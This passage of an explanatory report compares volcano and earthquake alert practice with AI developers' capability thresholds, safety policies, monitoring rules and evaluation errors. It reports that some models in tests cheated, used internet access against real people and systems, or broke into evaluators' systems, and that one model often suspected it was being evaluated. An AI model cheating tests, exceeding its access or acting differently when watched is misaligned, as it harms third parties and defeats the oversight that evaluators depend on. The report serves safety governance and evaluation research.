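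Two years later, appeal judges cleared all six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to a suspended two-year term, as Mackinnon (2014) reported. The judges acquitted him over 16 of the deaths but not the other 13, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* (2014). On 20 November 2015, Italy's highest court confirmed that the scientists had committed no crime, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, from the national geophysics institute INGV. The court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, as Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports.

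Civil judges have disagreed about how much the reassurance mattered. One court ordered the Italian government to pay €8 million to 30 plaintiffs because of De Bernardinis's statements, according to L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families*. Another refused compensation over the deaths of several students because it found that they had carelessly chosen to stay indoors, according to L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti furono incauti* (2024).

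In the end, the criminal courts punished only the official who had misstated the science. This offers scientific advisers only limited reassurance, because the six scientists spent more than five years under indictment or on trial.

Jordan sees L'Aquila as a failure to keep advisers and decision-makers apart. Bretton, Gottsmann and Christie (2018), in *Hazard communication by volcanologists*, see it as a failure of scientists and officials to shape the assessment around the decisions people faced. Each explains a different part of what went wrong. Clearer roles might have stopped an official from announcing a scientific conclusion before the scientists had met. But they would not have improved the commission's statement, which was accurate but no help to a family deciding where to sleep. To improve it, someone had to tell the scientists that residents needed advice on precautions as well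 as an answer about prediction.

Bretton and colleagues also expect legal scrutiny to change what officials ask of scientists. Officials under pressure already tend to want certainty and a single agreed view. The threat of a trial could strengthen that preference and make scientists less willing to give an honest range.

### What the commission recommended

A few weeks after the earthquake, the Italian government asked ten scientists from nine countries, chaired by Jordan, how it should use short-term earthquake forecasts. In *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), they advised the government to give the public regularly updated probabilities, even when nothing unusual is happening. People would then know what probability is normal, and officials would not have to introduce a new kind of information during a crisis. They also recommended testing forecasting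 models against later earthquakes, standardising alert procedures, and using costs and benefits to set the probabilities at which alert levels change.

The last recommendation is the hardest to follow. A short-term forecast can put the probability of a large earthquake at 100 to 1,000 times its long-term average and still below 1% a day. The commission looked at six countries with high earthquake risk and found that none had systematically studied what people should do at such odds. Japan has had the same difficulty with its advisories since then.

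*Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts* describes the forecasting systems that Italy, New Zealand and the United States have since set up. The 20 forecasting experts consulted for the paper agreed that scientists should design their public forecasts together with the people who use them. The roles can still be separate, because users can help decide how a forecast looks without influencing the probability in it.

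### Words and numbers

Scientists who give a probability still have to choose between a number and a word such as "unlikely". When Doyle and colleagues gave people a forecast for an imaginary volcano, fewer chose to evacuate the nearby town if the forecast used words than if it used equivalent numbers. Participants also found the words more ambiguous. The difference was larger among scientists, perhaps because they are more used to numbers and consider them more certain.

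Hudson-Doyle, Johnston and colleagues (2011) found that scientists and non-scientists translate verbal probabilities into different numbers. This can change a decision even if everyone agrees on the action threshold. Suppose a scientist writes in a bulletin that an eruption is "unlikely", meaning 15%, and an official reads that as 5%. If the threshold for evacuation is 10%, the scientist expects an evacuation and the official sees no need for one. Writing "unlikely (15% in the next week)" would prevent that.

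These experiments used imaginary emergencies, and a higher evacuation rate does not necessarily mean better decisions. Still, the results are a good reason to give probabilities in numbers as well as words, especially when the threshold for action is a number.

Doyle and colleagues also found that, when dealing with uncertainty, scientists focused on the quality and amount of information, while non-scientists focused on what to do. A bulletin that carefully describes the data may therefore satisfy the scientists who wrote it but not help an emergency manager decide how to act.

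### Plans agreed before the crisis

Scientists and officials can settle many of these questions while a volcano is quiet. They have drawn up joint plans for volcanoes in Alaska, the Cascades, Hawaii and the area around Mammoth Lakes. According to Fearnley and Beaven, such a plan describes the volcano's history and hazards, lists the landowners and agencies involved, and sets out what they will do in a crisis. Some of each observatory's own procedures also depend on the alert level.

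Agencies can also write public announcements in advance, as the 1985 United Nations report on volcanic emergencies recommended to limit panic. This would have helped in L'Aquila, where scientists could have checked an announcement beforehand explaining that large earthquakes were unlikely but possible, and what people in weak buildings might do. De Bernardinis could still have ignored it, but he would not have had to improvise.

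Much of the benefit comes from writing the plan together. Scientists and users meet repeatedly and learn what each level would mean for each agency, and the users learn how worried the scientists are likely to be at each stage. A new official who receives only the finished document misses most of this.

People have to judge at the time whether the readings justify a higher level, and whether the usual evacuation route is safe if ash is falling on it. A plan can set out in advance who makes those judgements, how soon they must do so, and who takes over if they cannot be reached. At Nevado del Ruiz, settling those questions beforehand might have mattered more than having a better map.

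Plans also differ in how firmly they tie an action to a level. If level 3 only requires officials to meet, they can still hesitate. If it requires an evacuation, the scientists who raise the level are in effect ordering it, which is what Papale objects to. The objection is weaker if officials approved the rule beforehand, because the scientists are then applying a decision that officials had the authority to make. Whoever can halt an AI release should therefore approve the tripwire's test and the response before anyone knows the result.

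### Lowering the level

Plans usually give more detail on raising an alert than on ending one. The 2006 US standard was meant to work equally well for raising and lowering alert levels, but Fearnley and Beaven report that scientists find it difficult to decide when to lower a level because unrest and eruptions can last so long.

The cost-loss rule applies to deciding when people can return as well as when they should leave. In the earlier Vesuvius example, evacuation costs €8,000 per resident over three months, or about €620 a week. If the volcano erupts, the evacuation prevents an average loss of €80,000 per resident. Keeping people away for another week is therefore worthwhile if the chance of an eruption that week is above about 0.8%, regardless of how much has already been spent.

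In practice, officials should wait for a somewhat lower probability before letting people return, because sending them home and moving them out again has its own cost. Suppose that six successive bulletins put the chance of an eruption over the next three months at 9%, 11%, 9%, 12%, 8% and 4%. If people leave and return at the same 10% threshold, they evacuate twice. If they leave at 10% but return only below 5%, they evacuate once. They are also away longer, so the gap between the two thresholds should be no wider than the cost of moving justifies.

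The same reasoning applies to AI safeguards, but some decisions to relax them can't be reversed. A developer can restore a restriction on its own service within hours, whereas it can't take back the files needed to run a model once it has published them. It should therefore want much stronger evidence before publishing them.

Fear of blame may also lead officials to keep a level high for too long. Someone who lowers it just before an eruption can expect an inquiry, while the harm from leaving it up is spread over thousands of people and harder to trace to one decision. But people stop paying attention to a level that never changes. Kīlauea erupted so continuously that its level stayed at Orange, and some users came to see this as normal. One emergency manager made the same complaint about the US terrorism alert, which often stayed at one level for years.

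One remedy is to give each alert an end date, as Japan does when it asks people to be especially careful for a week. Anyone who wants to extend the alert then has to give a reason. End dates suit earthquakes better than volcanoes, because the extra danger after a large earthquake usually fades fairly predictably, while volcanic unrest can get worse after months of little change. For a volcano, it is safer to set a date for reviewing the alert level than a date on which it automatically falls.

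## How AI capability thresholds are defined and what they trigger

AI developers publish policies that list the abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model has one. They do not publish a current alert level for each model, as observatories do for each volcano. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the evaluation group METR.

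### Compute, capability and risk

Some AI laws set thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, starts at 10²⁶. The developer knows before training begins how many operations it will use, and outsiders can estimate the total from the number of chips and how long they ran.

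Compute is a poor guide to danger, though, because developers keep getting more out of each operation. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, a rate used as an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below California's threshold. A year later it would fall below the EU's threshold too.

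A capability threshold is more closely tied to the harm. But someone has to test for the ability, and the tests can miss an ability the model has or detect one it lacks. The results also don't account for who can use the model or what safeguards are in place.

A risk threshold limits the estimated chance of harm that remains after safeguards. For example, suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that someone tries to use a model for a biological attack, a 1 in 10 chance that they get past the safeguards, and a 1 in 20 chance that the attack succeeds. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, which is below a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the safeguards fail half the time instead, the risk is 1 in 4,000, which exceeds the limit. Volcanologists multiply probabilities in the same way when they use event trees, but they have far more evidence for each probability.

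The same model can rank quite differently on the three kinds of threshold. For example, a hypothetical model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations might be able to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, but be available to only 50 vetted laboratories.

| Basis | What someone has to know | Where this model stands |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How many operations the training took | Above the EU's line, below California's |
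| Capability | What the model can do | Above the threshold |
| Estimated risk | Who might misuse it, and how well the safeguards work | Possibly below the limit, until the developer opens it to the public |

Compute thresholds are most useful for deciding which developers have to test their models, much as geologists decide which volcanoes to monitor with instruments. A capability threshold can then trigger safeguards, and a risk estimate can show whether those safeguards are enough. The risk estimate is the easiest of the three to skew, because it depends on more guesses and the company that wants to release the model usually makes those guesses.

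### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. For each threshold, the company separately lists what it plans to do by itself and what it thinks every frontier developer should be able to show.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its current protections or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
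| Help with novel weapons of these kinds | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | The same argument for well-resourced groups |
| Misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies and on how it monitors them | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
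| Automated research | Log and analyse all critical development work, pursue ambitious security projects and publish externally reviewed reports | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious employees and the AI itself |

A model meets the threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain these weapons and use them. Anthropic's current protections, which it calls ASL-3, include programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, limits on who gets exemptions, and security against model theft.

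The threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how a system is used. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets, so a company could move a model across the threshold by giving it more access, without changing its capabilities. A comparable volcano alert level would rise when tour boats started visiting the crater, even if the volcano itself had not changed.

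Anthropic's staff assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. If they want to proceed largely because other companies' models pose similar risks, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Anthropic must get an external review if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information.

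For models past the automated-research threshold, Anthropic promises to delay development or release as needed in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for its safety. Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, which is probably when Anthropic would lose the most by delaying. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

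### What the February 2026 rewrite changed

Anthropic's original policy was closer to an earthquake trigger. The company had to repeat its tests whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, or after three months. It also had to leave a sixfold safety buffer, so a model that barely passed one test would still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level after a fourfold increase.

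In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such a gap with confidence. It replaced the buffer with informal estimates and lengthened the interval between tests to six months. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, which largely removed its tripwires, since a tripwire needs a result fixed in advance. Staff instead had to argue from all the evidence that a model was far enough from each threshold.

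That left more to judgement, which became harder to exercise. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The ability to do so was a threshold at the time. But Anthropic wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

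Two weeks later the company rewrote the whole policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, compares the versions. Anthropic removed its description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. That description had implied that the company would pause if it could not make the models safe. Anthropic also moved protection against theft by state-level hackers from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry, and it stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead.

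Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Williams and Freund also report a second reason, which was that the old policy discouraged honesty because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work.

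Some of New Zealand's volcanologists had a milder form of this incentive when they voted on alert levels. Anthropic addressed the problem by making the response depend less strictly on the level. It could also have let someone who doesn't bear the burden of the response decide the level. Anthropic agrees that this would be better in the long run, and writes that third parties should ideally decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

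### Broken promise or honest correction

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first. They worried that Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise to pause would have damaged its reputation far more than admitting in a published report that the risk is high. A pause would also have shown governments that a leading developer thought the danger was serious. Some people felt deceived because Anthropic had let them believe that the promise was binding.

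The promise had always included an exception, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, a footnote let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. This already gave the company much of the freedom it later used.

Williams and Freund came to view Anthropic's decision more favourably after comparing its options. They think openly dropping the promise was better than either keeping it and pausing or keeping it and using the exception. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little risk even when that was false. They also point out that Anthropic did not weaken any existing protection, and that its Risk Reports cover models it uses only internally.

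Their case for honesty is convincing about the old promise, especially if Anthropic was never likely to pause, as they suspected. It is weaker as a defence of the new policy, because the rewrite also reversed the default. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if competitors raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead. The reversal matters most when Anthropic cannot tell what competitors are doing, which it expects to happen often, because the weaker safeguards then stay in place instead of the stronger ones.

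Williams and Freund also feared that other companies might copy the looser promises without the extra reporting, because many had modelled their policies on Anthropic's. They wanted more promises that do not depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for safety work, and complained that Anthropic was still "grading its own homework".

Anthropic has changed the policy four times since the rewrite, and some of the changes relate to that complaint. In April 2026 it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review and veto the choice of reviewers. In July it promised to disclose every redaction, but it stopped promising the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees.

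### OpenAI and the Astra case

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of danger, High and Critical, for biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A High model could worsen existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open up new ones. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

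OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company decided on 7 August 2026 that a model called Astra might have reached Critical, the top level, in cybersecurity. Without waiting for confirmation, OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to work on Astra and began monitoring the model whenever it used software tools. On 1 September, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. Given suitable tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them "without a person guiding each step".

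Because OpenAI acted on a possible crossing, the safeguards were in place 25 days before it was sure the threshold had been crossed. An alert threshold below the critical level is meant to allow this kind of early action. OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It gave two reasons for slowing down, the possible crossing and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

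OpenAI also set a rule for what happens when its monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An official who is uncertain about a volcano, by contrast, can put off acting until the next bulletin. Pausing by default is sensible when a pause would do little harm compared with what might escape. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

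In November, OpenAI added further rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with safeguards for each. During research, models train without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research job to stop, and the model's output should end within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These rules meet the definition of a tripwire better than most capability thresholds, because anyone can see whether a model has reached the internet. But they respond to something a model has already done, so they give less lead time than a capability test.

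OpenAI still promises to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, the kind of promise Anthropic dropped. But *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes a provision that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This exception makes the two companies' positions closer than their wording suggests.

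OpenAI is moving from thresholds towards arguments for safety, as Anthropic has done. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This would shift the burden of proof from critics, who have to show that a model is dangerous under a threshold, to developers, although developers would still judge their own documents.

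### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. This is partly a risk threshold, because expected harm depends on how many people would try to cause it.

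Google DeepMind's framework is unusual in including an alert threshold. The company runs "early warning evaluations" and sets the threshold to trigger an alert if a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. Internal governance bodies then review a response plan, and for dangerous forms of misuse they must accept a written case for the model's safety before general release. Like its competitors, Google DeepMind reserves some freedom to depart from its framework, on the grounds that its measures may protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

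### What the law adds

California and the EU mostly leave developers to define dangerous abilities, and then hold them to their definitions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework with their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A developer that does not follow its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

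A developer may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore deters developers from quietly breaking a promise, but not from openly withdrawing one. It may even encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic handles legal requirements in documents separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and OpenAI (2026) did the same in May 2026 when it published a framework for California's law and the EU's code of practice. A company that breaks its voluntary policy therefore doesn't necessarily break the law.

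The EU goes further by requiring developers above the compute threshold to assess and reduce systemic risks, and most of the large ones do so by following the code. Developers who follow it are expected to define risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that their models have not yet reached, and to estimate when their models will reach it. They are also expected to add a safety margin for uncertainty in the assessment, whose size they choose. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

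The law has also changed which dangers companies have to cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its voluntary policy when it rewrote the policy, and gave no reason, according to Williams and Freund, but the EU's code still includes them.

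### OpenAI's proposal for limits that everyone shares

All three companies allow themselves to do less if their competitors do less. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a way around this on 30 November 2026. All the leading developers would observe the same limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The piece quotes their rule for raising the limits: "progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place."

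*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Altman and Brockman would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. They suggest using perplexity for the measurements, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

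Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each word (or part of a word) that actually comes next, and the score is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

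This has advantages over a compute threshold. It reflects better training methods as well as more computing, and it changes smoothly, so developers could see a limit approaching. But they would all have to use the same text, split it the same way and keep it out of their training data.

The larger difficulty is that perplexity, like an earthquake's magnitude, does not by itself determine the damage. Earthquake damage also depends on the shaking at a particular place. Similarly, two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in danger if one has had further training in hacking or has access to tools that the other lacks. Developers could use perplexity to decide when to examine a model more closely, but they would need other evidence to determine which safeguards it needs or whether people can still monitor it.

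Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman's proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers observe it, or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it. Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh on a proposal meant as a starting point, and a shared limit would at least address the competition that Anthropic gave as its reason for retreating.

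### Beside a volcano scale

AI policies differ most from a volcano scale in their rules for lowering the level. Volcanic unrest fades, but a finished model does not lose abilities on its own, and new tools may add to them. A developer could reasonably lower its assessment if better tests showed that the model had never had the ability, or relax safeguards if outside defences improved. Companies have also changed the scale itself. Anthropic once treated the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 it turned that threshold into a checkpoint that called only for more testing and preparation, because it no longer thought abilities at that level needed them.

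| | US volcano scale | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of levels | Four | Four thresholds for different dangers, not steps on one scale | Two in each category | One or two for each danger |
| Basis | Unrest, eruptions and their hazards | Ability, and in one case how heavily people rely on the model | Ability | Ability, judged partly by expected harm |
| Who decides | The observatory's scientist in charge | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal group | Internal governance bodies |
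| Linked action | None fixed nationally; other agencies decide | The company's own safeguards and reports, with a delay promised in two situations | Safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical | A response plan, and for misuse a safety case before general release |
| Rule for lowering | The same definitions as for raising, though scientists find the timing hard | None for a threshold already met; the board can approve a new policy | Can relax safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Can depart from the framework if other developers do not adopt similar measures |

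## How AI capability tests miss dangers or raise false alarms

A capability evaluation, like a seismometer, can read too low or too high. Engineers can check a seismometer by shaking it a known amount, but AI testers have no model with a known level of danger to check a test against, so they mostly have to infer the test's errors from its design.

### Why a score can be too low

A model's score depends partly on how well the testers set it up. To attack a computer system, for example, a model needs good instructions and software (often called scaffolding) that lets it run commands and see the results. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) notes that an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, later did much better at hacking challenges than Google first reported, probably because of further training and better scaffolding. A developer that tests a model once, with mediocre scaffolding,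 could miss abilities that users later find.

Testers may also miss a danger by giving a model too few attempts. On a set of machine-learning research problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged roughly 10–30% of what human experts achieve, but its best attempts occasionally matched or beat a good human-written solution. Whether the average or the best attempt matters more depends on the danger. If a model can break into a computer system one time in twenty, a hacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and will know when an attempt has worked. Someone trying to grow a virus can't make 50 attempts overnight, so the average is a better guide to that danger.

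Some tests leave out resources that a real attacker would have, such as internet access. Google dropped 5 of 81 easy hacking challenges and 2 of 7 research problems because they need internet access, which it forbids during tests for security reasons. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed internet access in one of its hacking tests to give models the tools an attacker has. In a few runs, models used it to act against real people and systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. AISI was ready to resume most testing at about the start of October. The new controls were clearly necessary, but they make tests less like real attacks, so scores are more likely to be too low.

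Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

### Why a score can be too high

A model trained on a test's answers can repeat them without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Google guards against this in some of its safety tests by withholding the prompts from the team that builds the model.

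Models can also cheat. AISI has counted cheating attempts in its tests, and treats the count as a minimum because its monitoring software may miss some. In one case, AISI accidentally gave a model a hacking test that was impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. If it had found the answer there, its score would have overstated its ability at the task being tested, though the break-in itself would have been alarming.

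A high score can also overstate a model's ability because the test is easier than the real task. Many hacking tests are puzzles in which a model breaks into a simulated server to find a hidden piece of information. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75 of 76 puzzles set at a college student's level, but only 1 of 13 set at an experienced professional's level.

The gap between test and reality is probably widest in biology, where much of the skill is practical. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside testers found that the model could save time for technically trained people but was of little use to people with less training, and sometimes hindered them. Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices using AI models in a laboratory with novices using only the internet. Google found no evidence in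 the trial or its other tests that Gemini 3 Pro would help novices enough to cause severe harm. A trial like this comes closer to measuring the danger than a written test, but it is slow, and this one covered earlier models.

### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

A model can't help someone make a biological weapon unless it can supply certain facts. Google describes the knowledge tested by its multiple-choice questions as "necessary, but not sufficient" for harm. A model that fails such a test is probably safe in this respect, but one that passes may still be no help in the laboratory, so a pass doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

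A poor score rules out only the dangers that depend on the skill tested. Failing Google's older hacking puzzles could show that a model was unable to carry out a whole attack by itself. But the puzzles left out some parts of an attack, so a model that failed them might still have helped a human hacker with those parts.

A test can rule out danger only while a good share of harmless models fail it. Suppose one new model in ten has a dangerous ability, and 99% of the dangerous models pass a test of background knowledge. The table compares a time when few harmless models know the material with one when nearly all do.

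| Harmless models that pass | All models that fail | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 0.2% | 27% |
| 95% | 5% | 2% | 10% |

In the first row, the developer can stop worrying about most of its models. In the second, 95% of models pass, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous is about one in ten, the same as before the test. The test has become saturated, meaning nearly every model does well on it.

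Confirming a danger takes a more direct demonstration, such as showing that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. But a developer that waits for a demonstration loses its lead time, because the ability already exists by then.

Saturation also makes numerical test results less precise. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in either direction, and more for the newest models. A week later, METR wrote that even its enlarged task set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A developer worried about models that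 can do 40-hour tasks could not reliably tell from this estimate whether the model had reached that level.

Anthropic had a similar problem with Opus 4.6. Under its May 2025 policy, the company could conclude that a model had reached neither of its thresholds for automated research if the model failed an easier checkpoint, a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Opus 4.6 was probably too good at these tasks for the checkpoint to be useful, which would explain why, in February 2026, Anthropic had to rely on assessments that it called more subjective than it would like.

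### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Under the same 2025 policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

Anthropic has a capability threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below it not to need stronger protections, but had improved on related tasks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to protect its next most advanced model more strongly, even if it had not yet established that this was necessary. It wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and it expected to learn from using them.

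That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring a virus, and some outside testers said it was different in kind from any model they had tried. The tests still showed differences between models, since Claude Sonnet 4, another new model, did not come near the threshold. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it released the model in May 2025 with its ASL-3 protections in place.

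The classifiers, which screen requests and answers, at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also ran slower checks afterwards and paid people who reported ways around the classifiers. To make the model harder to steal, the company limited how much data could leave its systems and required two people to authorise certain actions.

Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. No one seems to have published a finding either way. Anthropic has kept the protections for later models, but that is weak evidence about whether Opus 4 itself needed them. The decision therefore can't be counted in the table of outcomes as either a hit or a false alarm. It was still sensible, because the burden of the precautions was far smaller than the harm they guarded against, and Anthropic gained practice it would need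 for later models anyway.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro alert

Google sets its alert thresholds to give notice before a model reaches a critical level. In spring 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed its "early warning alert threshold" for help with cyberattacks, although the model solved only 4 of 12 hard challenges in Google's main hacking test.

Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within a few months. It planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on protections. In May it repeated some of the tests on an updated version, which again solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges and did not reach the critical level.

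By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro could solve 11 of the 12 challenges but none of the 13 in a newer set. Google concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold but had not reached the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro later had the same result, according to ConductAtlas.

In the spring, Google had described its hard challenges as representative of real-world attacks. If they were, a model that solved 11 of 12 should have been near or past the critical level. The newer results suggest that the original challenges were easier than real attacks, in which case the alert probably came earlier than Google intended.

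Google also redefined the critical level between the two reports. In the spring, it meant help that cut the cost of a major attack at least tenfold. By November, it meant enough help to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have met the spring definition.

So the alert was not clearly false. By Google's account, no model reached the critical level in the following months, but scores on the original hard challenges rose very quickly. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google at first limited access to Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer model with strong hacking abilities, to vetted defenders.

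Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version designed to consider several hypotheses before answering, had reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After further analysis, Google concluded that it had not. This is one of the few AI alarms that anyone has resolved, though Google both raised it and judged it false.

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, called it "chilling" that Google alone had set the cyber threshold, judged whether a model had crossed it and chosen the response. They wanted outsiders to help set thresholds, with safety margins for uncertainty. Google also chose the threshold's later definition, which supports their complaint.

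### How large a safety buffer has to be

An alert threshold for AI has to allow for growth in capability between tests, much as an earthquake alert has to go out before the shaking peaks. The worst case is a model that scores just below the threshold, because it won't be tested again until the next round, and the developer then needs time to put safeguards in place.

Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report from November. If tests come every three months and safeguards take another month, the gap is four months, and ability can grow by a factor of

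2^(4/3.6) ≈ 2.2

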